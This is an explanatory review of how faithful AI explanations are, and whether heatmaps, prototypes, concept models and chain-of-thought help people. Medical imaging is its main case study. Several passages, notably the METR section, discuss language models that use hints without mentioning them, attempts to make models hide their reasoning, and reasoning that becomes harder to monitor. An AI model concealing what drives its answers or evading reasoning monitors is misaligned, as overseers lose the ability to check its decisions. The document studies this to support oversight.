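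The instructions for the predictor matter because it might solve the altered question itself instead of predicting the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses instructions warning that the model makes mistakes and that a correct answer isn't necessarily the right prediction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions of a model's behavior by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for all the main models it tested. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. This is good evidence that such texts contain information about how a model behaves, but even for the best models, explanations removed only about a third of the prediction errors.

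*Would this change your answer?*, a study from August 2026, found no such benefit. It tested explanations from two Qwen models with five predictors, and the ordinary models' explanations didn't improve any predictor's accuracy. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong. The study suggests that the conflict with the earlier result may be due to different tasks, so explanations that help on one kind of question may not help on another.

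The test also depends on which changes the researchers think of trying. In the lending example, the explanation might correctly predict the effect of every change in debt or income while the model also penalises certain postcodes. The researchers would miss this unless they also changed the postcode in an application.

### Disagreement between metrics

Removal measures can rank the same attributions in opposite orders, and metrics for written explanations conflict too. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers. Averaged over the four models, the metrics disagreed about an explanation's faithfulness in 48.3% of samples from ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and in 50.4% over all six datasets.

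The first metric averages three scores, which measure whether questions drawn from the explanation can be answered from it, whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another option, and whether the model detects that information is missing when key words are deleted. The second metric edits the explanation as little as possible to support another option. If the model chooses that option when given the edited version, the original explanation counts as faithful.

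Some of the disagreement comes from turning the first metric's average into a yes or no. Dhaini and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its score reaches the 75th percentile for its dataset and model. If more explanations pass one metric than the other, the two metrics must disagree on some of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 109 more of the 250 explanations passed the first metric than the second, so the metrics had to disagree on at least about 44% of them. They disagreed on 52%. On ECQA, the difference in pass rates explains only about 19 of the 48 percentage points of disagreement, and the rest arises because the metrics pick out different explanations.

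Another weakness of both metrics is that they test how the model responds to an explanation it is given, which may have little to do with how it reached its first answer. A model that treats any text it is given as true would always pass the second metric. Dhaini and colleagues accept that neither metric directly reveals the causes of the original answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because both the answer and the explanation can change from one run to the next. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate. Running each question several times would help with the variation, but the loss of accuracy means that a model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

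### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of it false. In the three small models they tested, at least 80% of the reasoning that followed a hint didn't mention it. In another test of these cases, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer.

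Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, Gemma 3 mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts close to 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was metadata or black squares, more attempts made little difference. The researchers take the rise with more attempts as a sign that explanations that leave out the hint are often merely incomplete.

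This is weaker support than it seems. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 16 independent answers mentions it is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%.

A user normally reads only one answer and would miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't prove the stated reasons false. But if a hint decided the answer, an explanation that omits it is inadequate for a user who wants to know why the model gave that answer, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

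METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gave a stronger reply in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It pointed out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning should reveal more when the model needs it to do the task.

To test this, the researchers collected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and added clues about the answers. Some clues gave the answer outright, and others took several steps to decipher. A correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. The researchers also measured how well each model could decipher each clue without reasoning.

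METR distinguishes a strict standard, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, from a relaxed one, which requires only that it include all the main steps. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the reasoning multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and attributes the numbers to a dream. This reasoning fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

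Another language model, given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. If only 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so a person would still have to check the flagged cases.

METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. Moderate efforts to make the models hide their reasoning didn't change the results much. The finding is reassuring about behaviour that takes several steps to plan, such as concealed sabotage. It's less reassuring about a lending model that penalises a postcode or a medical model that reacts to the word "portable", because a model can use either cue without mentioning it.

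METR's results also come from models available in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

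## Experiments with people who use the explanations

Researchers have to test explanations on people to find out whether they improve decisions, because even a faithful explanation can be useless to the person who reads it. If a saliency map accurately shows that a network relied on the lower left lung, a doctor who was already looking there learns little from it. An unfaithful explanation may persuade her, for instance when a language model supports a wrong diagnosis with true textbook facts that had no effect on its answer.

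### What the experiments measure

In some experiments, people predict the model's output, and in others they try to spot its errors. A more direct measure is the accuracy of the person and the model together. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) calls their performance complementary if they do better together than either does alone. It also warns that testing how well people predict a model's output can be misleading about how well they will make decisions with its help.

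Joint accuracy depends on what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong:

joint accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery,

where a is the model's accuracy, agreement is the share of its right outputs that people follow, and recovery is the share of its wrong outputs that people replace with the right answer. Low recovery is a sign of overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong.

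Suppose people follow 90% of a model's right outputs and correct 50% of its wrong ones, and an explanation that makes the model more persuasive changes these figures to 95% and 40%. If the model is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy rises from 82% to 84%. If it is right half the time, joint accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%. The same explanation can therefore raise joint accuracy in ordinary use and lower it in an experiment that includes unusually many errors, as many experiments do.

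### Heatmaps and prototypes on the same task

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, with the constrained models BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online. Most of the studies used the CUB bird photographs, with the species names hidden so that people had to rely on the explanations.

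In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column of the table covers only birds that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Kind | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
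|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | Constrained | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Constrained | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | Constrained | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They believed fewer of them with the constrained models, but Grad-CAM was much better for picking out the correct species. This advantage disappeared when the model was wrong. In those cases, people picked the correct species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

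These results don't clearly favour either kind of explanation. The 14-point difference between Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet on wrong predictions is only about twice its standard error. The two methods also had different interfaces. People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations had to rate how similar each pair of image patches looked, which may have made them more critical.

BagNet's heatmaps are a faithful explanation that people can't use. BagNet adds up the values in each species' heatmap and chooses the species with the highest total, so the maps fully determine its output. To predict that output, people only had to find the strongest of four maps. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the maps for the leading species look very similar.

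For prototype models, people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown such mismatches with altered images, but these were ordinary photographs. The participants understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly.

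*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, although many prototype networks use the scores and compare prototypes from all species. The criticism is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. ProtoPNet's explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. If few people can take all that in, its completeness is of little use to most people.

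Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate than one with them before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Heatmaps and similar photographs

Prototypes let people compare a new picture with familiar ones, and an ordinary network can provide similar comparisons once it is trained. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents as most similar to the new picture. The researchers asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject the network's labels for everyday objects or dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it, and most also saw one kind of explanation.

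| Explanation | Accuracy on objects | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence in a label. The heatmap in the fourth row comes from a separate program that highlights the main object in any photograph, so it can't be faithful to the network. On objects, people who used this heatmap did about as well as those who used the two attribution methods. A heatmap may therefore help mainly by drawing attention to the object, regardless of which pixels the network used.

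The similar photographs seem to help people with objects and hurt them with dogs. However, the network was wrong on two-thirds of the test images, many of them adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for natural photographs to match how often the network errs in practice. People shown similar photographs then got the best result on dogs, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that automatically accepted every label above a certain confidence. People shown heatmaps or only confidence scores did worse than this rule. Most explanations made people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right.

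With the same reweighting, people did better than the automatic rule on everyday objects. The rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. People can catch some of the network's mistakes on objects they know, such as teapots, but few can tell two similar breeds of dog apart, and a heatmap over the dog's body doesn't help them learn the difference.

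Nguyen et al. and Kim et al. both found that standard scores for how well a heatmap covers the object hardly predicted how well people performed when using the heatmap. Those scores don't measure faithfulness, so the findings don't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to users.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model with a serious flaw. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

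One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmaps exposed such flaws by highlighting irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common at that age.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps reduced the loss from the biased model by about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little or not at all, but even a 7.2-point gain would not offset the 11.3-point loss.

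This suggests that a post-hoc explanation may not expose a shortcut in everyday use. The heatmaps highlighted the right evidence, but a clinician had to realise that a highlighted bone meant the model was reacting to age. A shortcut such as the word "portable" on an X-ray might be easier to recognise. A constrained model that listed "patient over 80" as a reason might also have been clearer, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

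Heatmaps have worked much better in a manufacturing task. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that adding them reduced domain experts' median error rate to a fifth. This may be because a factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether it has a fault.

### Concepts that people can check

Concept bottleneck models should make such checking easier, because a person can compare a concept such as "striped chest" with the bird in the picture. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another told apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items. The model used only six concepts per task and was right on eight of the ten items.

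| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

People with concepts did slightly better than the model's 80% and significantly better than people without help. Overall, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the model's label, which is the more relevant comparison for this dispute. But concepts helped people resist the model's errors on the emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw the label and fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

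In the sparrow task, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. But this exclusion undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since the remaining people may simply have tried harder. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no such difference in the email task. This is some evidence against the objection, though extra effort may help less with emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to judge.

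The conditions also favoured the concept model. The researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand, which removed the main fault found in the audit of bird classifiers. People would have much more to check with 112 concepts and 200 species.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin conditions with a concept bottleneck model that was right on 70% of them. All twelve could inspect and change the concepts, and one group also saw saliency maps, a post-hoc explanation. The group with saliency maps was right 81.7% of the time and the other group 75.0%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the two kinds of explanation may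 work best together.

The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they changed a concept, compared with 81.8% on the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model to the right degree. But the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

### Highlighted words and written reasons

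Experiments on text have found similar overreliance. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the gains in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* arose because explanations made people more likely to accept the model's decision, whether it was right or wrong.

Written explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

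Written explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model alone answered 60% of them correctly.

| What people saw | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

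People who saw only the prediction followed it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right and answered correctly in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong, so they would have scored higher by always copying it. The language model's explanations raised both figures. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reader can notice a bad step. The benefit doesn't depend on the explanation being faithful, because a sound argument for the right answer is useful however the model reached that answer.

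For factual claims, people need outside evidence to check an explanation against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people could read the evidence themselves. They saw either highlighted words, written reasons, a chain of thought or no explanation. The explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Patients who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually don't have such evidence to check.

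An explanation can also push people towards a particular answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In a pilot study, explanations from some methods seemed to favour the answer "human". Such explanations would look helpful in a test of mostly human writing.

### Reviews of many experiments

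Reviews also report mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. Unlike a meta-analysis, which would combine the effects into one estimate, this count gives a trial with 20 clinicians the same weight as one with 450. The studies that found no effect may also have been too small to detect one.

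In one study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, a model's predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review that describes this study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Outside medicine, *Explain To Decide* (2023) found that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI in some studies and made no difference in others. It suggests that task difficulty matters, since people don't need an explanation for a decision they can easily make alone.

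### Experts, long use and auditors

Most of these experiments tested people without expertise in the task. Nguyen and colleagues repeated theirs with 11 machine-learning researchers, who were right 76.7% of the time with similar photographs and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. But their expertise was in neural networks, and a dog breeder might use the same pictures differently. Furby and colleagues' dermatology study tested 12 people with expertise in the task, which is a small sample.

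The experiments are also short. A typical HIVE session lasted between 7 and 14 minutes, and Bogani and colleagues never told people whether their answers were right. A radiologist who works with a model for a year would learn of some of its mistakes and might notice which explanations tend to come with them. She might also stop reading the explanations. Furby and colleagues saw people change concepts less often as the sessions went on, but they may have either learned how the model worked or lost interest.

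Auditors have a different job from all these participants. A clinician has a few minutes to decide about one patient, while an auditor can spend weeks on one model, comparing thousands of explanations and rerunning the model on altered inputs. If heatmaps highlight bones in hundreds of elderly patients, an auditor can check whether age affects the output, even if each clinician saw only a few of those maps. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, 200 people rated dog classifiers with hidden shortcuts. This is closer to auditing, but the participants could not run the classifiers on their own pictures.

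## Case studies from medical imaging

Medicine is a harder test of the dispute than classifying birds or film reviews, because errors can do serious harm and researchers have built both black-box and interpretable models for the same task. The clearest example is Mirai and AsymMirai, which both predict breast cancer from mammograms (breast X-rays). Mirai is a deep network, and AsymMirai is a simplified version that relies only on differences between the left and right breast.

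### How Mirai and AsymMirai work

A screening mammogram consists of four images, two of each breast, one taken from above and one at an angle. Mirai passes each image through the same convolutional network, which turns it into a grid of features. A transformer then combines the four grids and estimates the risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. Mirai's developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients. Its design does not show which image features determine its estimates.

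In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) ran Mirai on collections that showed only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image for the missing one, and Mirai rated every patient as low risk. They then mirrored the images in complete examinations, and Mirai again predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. This test doesn't show how much ordinary predictions depend on asymmetry, because perfectly symmetrical breasts are out of distribution, but it suggested a simpler design.

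AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional network and drops the transformer. At each location, it measures how much the features of the left breast differ from those of the right. For each of the two angles, it finds the window with the largest difference, an area covering one twenty-fifth of the picture. Then

risk score = (largest difference from above + largest difference at an angle) / 2.

If the two differences are 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.55, which Donnelly and colleagues classify as high risk. A doctor can see both windows drawn on the mammogram but not what kind of difference the network found there, because the features still come from Mirai's opaque network.

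### The accuracy gap

Medical studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on up to 16,314 women screened at Emory, an American university hospital system. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

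| Cancer within | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.85) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) |
| 2 years | 0.69 (0.65 to 0.73) | 0.74 (0.70 to 0.78) |
| 3 years | 0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) | 0.72 (0.69 to 0.76) |
| 4 years | 0.67 (0.64 to 0.70) | 0.72 (0.69 to 0.75) |
| 5 years | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.69) | 0.71 (0.68 to 0.74) |

The one-year figures are the least useful, because some of those cancers may already have been present and neither model is meant for diagnosis. The two models differ significantly at every horizon in a test that accounts for both having scored the same women, although Donnelly and colleagues call their performance similar and note that the intervals overlap. At five years, Mirai is 0.21 above guessing and AsymMirai 0.16, so the simpler model keeps about three quarters of Mirai's advantage over guessing.

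The constraint may reduce performance somewhat more than the measured difference. Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on other Emory patients, while Mirai was trained on patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, so AsymMirai had the advantage of being tested on data more like its training data.

The choice of patients affects measured accuracy as much as the choice between these models. An earlier evaluation of Mirai at Emory included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they suspect a problem. Removing these lowered Mirai's five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71, about as much as the constraint did. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a concordance index (a measure similar to AUC) of 0.63 in Mexican women, and 0.55 on one manufacturer's machines.

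Both models also did worse for African American women than for white women. The three-year AUCs were 0.63 and 0.73 for AsymMirai, and 0.69 and 0.77 for Mirai. Although AsymMirai's last step is readable, the rest is an opaque network taken from Mirai. Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's disparity to that network, whose training data included few African American patients.

An interpretable model could also use a woman's medical history instead of her mammogram. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, a predecessor of Mirai achieved a five-year AUC of 0.68 from images alone, compared with 0.67 for logistic regression on ordinary risk factors. Combining the two data sources gave 0.70. Images have a much larger advantage in other comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast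 Cancer Risk Prediction* describes a network that performed about as well as Mirai, with AUCs of 0.78 or more, while two standard clinical risk models scored 0.57 and 0.52.

### What AsymMirai's windows show

AsymMirai works better as a replacement for Mirai than as an explanation of it. The two models' scores correlate at about 0.7, so a straight-line fit to AsymMirai's scores accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's. Donnelly and colleagues call left-right difference a key to Mirai's reasoning, but acknowledge that they can't explain Mirai's decision when the two models disagree.

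As a model in its own right, AsymMirai can reveal some of its mistakes. In one false alarm, the window lay over an asymmetry caused by one of the images leaving out a breast implant. In another, the technician had positioned the breast badly. A radiologist who sees such a window can discount the score. Mirai correctly gave the woman with the implants a low score, but it put the badly positioned case in the 84th percentile of risk and didn't explain why. These are selected examples, and Donnelly and colleagues didn't measure how often radiologists would catch such errors.

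They also found that AsymMirai did much better when its window stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. For 183 such women, its three-year AUC was 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only five of the 549 women with a stable window developed cancer, and the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off for "stable" after seeing where performance improved. These women may also have been easier to classify, and the main results don't include Mirai's AUC on them for comparison.

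### Prototypes for breast lesions

Unlike AsymMirai, which estimates future risk, IAIA-BL helps with deciding whether to biopsy a lump that is already visible. Barnett, Schwartz and Tao (2021) designed it to follow the steps a radiologist takes in making that decision. One important feature is the lump's margin, or edge, because a spiky margin is more worrying than a smooth one. IAIA-BL classifies the margin by comparing it with earlier cases, much as ProtoPNet compares parts of birds, and also predicts whether the lump is malignant.

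Barnett and colleagues found their model no less accurate at classifying margins than a black box trained on the same data. They also report that it highlighted the relevant parts of the image, while other methods highlighted healthy tissue and confounding information. These results are encouraging because the prototypes stand for something radiologists already look at. But classifying the margin is only an intermediate step, and a model could match a black box on it and still be worse at identifying cancer. Mammography datasets are also small, as Barnett and colleagues note, which makes a modest loss of accuracy hard to detect.

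### Signals that radiologists cannot see

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural networks can detect a signal in scans that experts can't see. Most radiologists believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Networks trained to predict self-reported race had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from other hospitals, and 0.81 on mammograms.

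The researchers looked for the source of the signal and couldn't find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65 at most. Removing information about bone density made little difference. In most cases, one ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole image. When they covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The highlighted regions mattered, but highlighting regions can't explain a signal spread over the whole image.

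*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different result with ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between institutions, and their predictions seemed to rely on known confounders. The signal for race may therefore depend on the type of scan.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the results don't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. The finding is still a problem for both sides of the dispute, because a saliency map won't show whether a diagnostic network relies on race, and a concept bottleneck built on an opaque backbone could leak information about race through its concept scores. AsymMirai may offer some protection because it compares the two breasts, which should largely cancel out a signal that affects both equally, but Donnelly and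 colleagues did not test this.

### Marks left by the hospital

Other hidden signals have nothing to do with the patient's body. Rudin's example of the word "portable" comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

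A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. A network could learn to rank patients this way, since another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays.

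To test whether networks exploit this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia in training data (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training data was changed so that an image's hospital was a stronger predictor of its diagnosis, the network performed better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from another hospital. These experiments, rather than an explanation of the network, provided strong evidence that it had learned a shortcut.

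The heatmaps made by Zech and colleagues were partly useful because they highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right. But the maps were for the network they had trained to recognise hospitals, so they already suspected the shortcut. The token was also not the only clue, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

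A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The researchers discovered why only by looking through the images. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a label for portable scanners. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with compressed photographs suggests that a prototype network's explanations might not reveal differences in image processing either.

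### Saliency maps compared with radiologists

If a network relies on signs of disease, a map of its evidence should usually point to the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the most representative point of each finding. The researchers then checked whether each marked point, and the peak of each saliency map, fell inside the outline.

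Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. However, it scored higher than the radiologists on a measure of overlap for two of the ten findings.

Poor localisation doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The network identified support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the peak of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the map misrepresented what the network used or the network used something other than the device.

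For a hospital, it may matter more whether a saliency map can signal that a prediction is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) examines this question with a convolutional network and a transformer. Both were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, trained on NIH X-rays, and then tested on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They are much smaller than the large medical models of 2026, and the study includes no constrained model.

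Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and checked whether this separated correct flags from false ones. They compared this measure with the network's confidence, which is how far its score exceeded the flagging threshold. The table shows the share of the convolutional network's flags that were false, first for all flags and then for the half that each measure ranked highest.

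| Flags kept | NIH | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Half with the maps most concentrated on the chest | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| Half with the highest confidence | – | 42.1% |

At NIH, choosing flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping all the flags. In Hanoi, choosing by maps helped, but less than choosing by confidence. A detector that combined maps with confidence measures, fitted on NIH data, did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence measures alone, because the relation between maps and errors was reversed there. Across all the sites and both networks, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUC from adding the maps before deployment.

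The maps can fail in this way without being unfaithful. For the convolutional network, the full Grad-CAM map adds up to a fixed multiple of the network's score minus a constant, so it shows exactly where the last layer's evidence lies. A confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, usually in the chest. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure because a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung would still pass, and a radiologist might notice what this measure misses.

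### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods can't support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital where the developers trained the model, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. However, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

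Rudin shares their distrust of post-hoc explanations but concludes the opposite, that hospitals should use models whose reasoning doctors can inspect. In an article quoted by HealthExec, Babic and colleagues take a position between the two. They say that requiring explanations seldom helps healthcare workers understand AI, but that an interpretable model may be worth some loss of accuracy where procedural fairness matters.

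The X-ray studies mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on how to find errors. Testing in Indiana exposed a shortcut that testing at the original hospitals had missed. External testing in Chapagai and colleagues' study showed that the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, a drop that no saliency map would have shown. The network still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well, so a new threshold might recover much of the loss.

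External validation can miss a shortcut, however, if every hospital's data contains it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then score well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. Researchers who suspect this can test the network on patients without tubes. If nobody suspects it, a heatmap or prototype that repeatedly highlights tubes might be the first clue. That possibility is the strongest reason in these studies to look inside a model that has passed validation.

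### What needs a prospective trial

All of these studies are retrospective, meaning they apply models to old images whose outcomes are already known. This is enough to compare two models on the same patients and to check whether a model works at another hospital, but it can distort the sample. Donnelly and colleagues could count a woman as cancer-free at five years only if she had a clear screening at least five years later, and only 5,419 of the 16,314 women had enough follow-up for that analysis.

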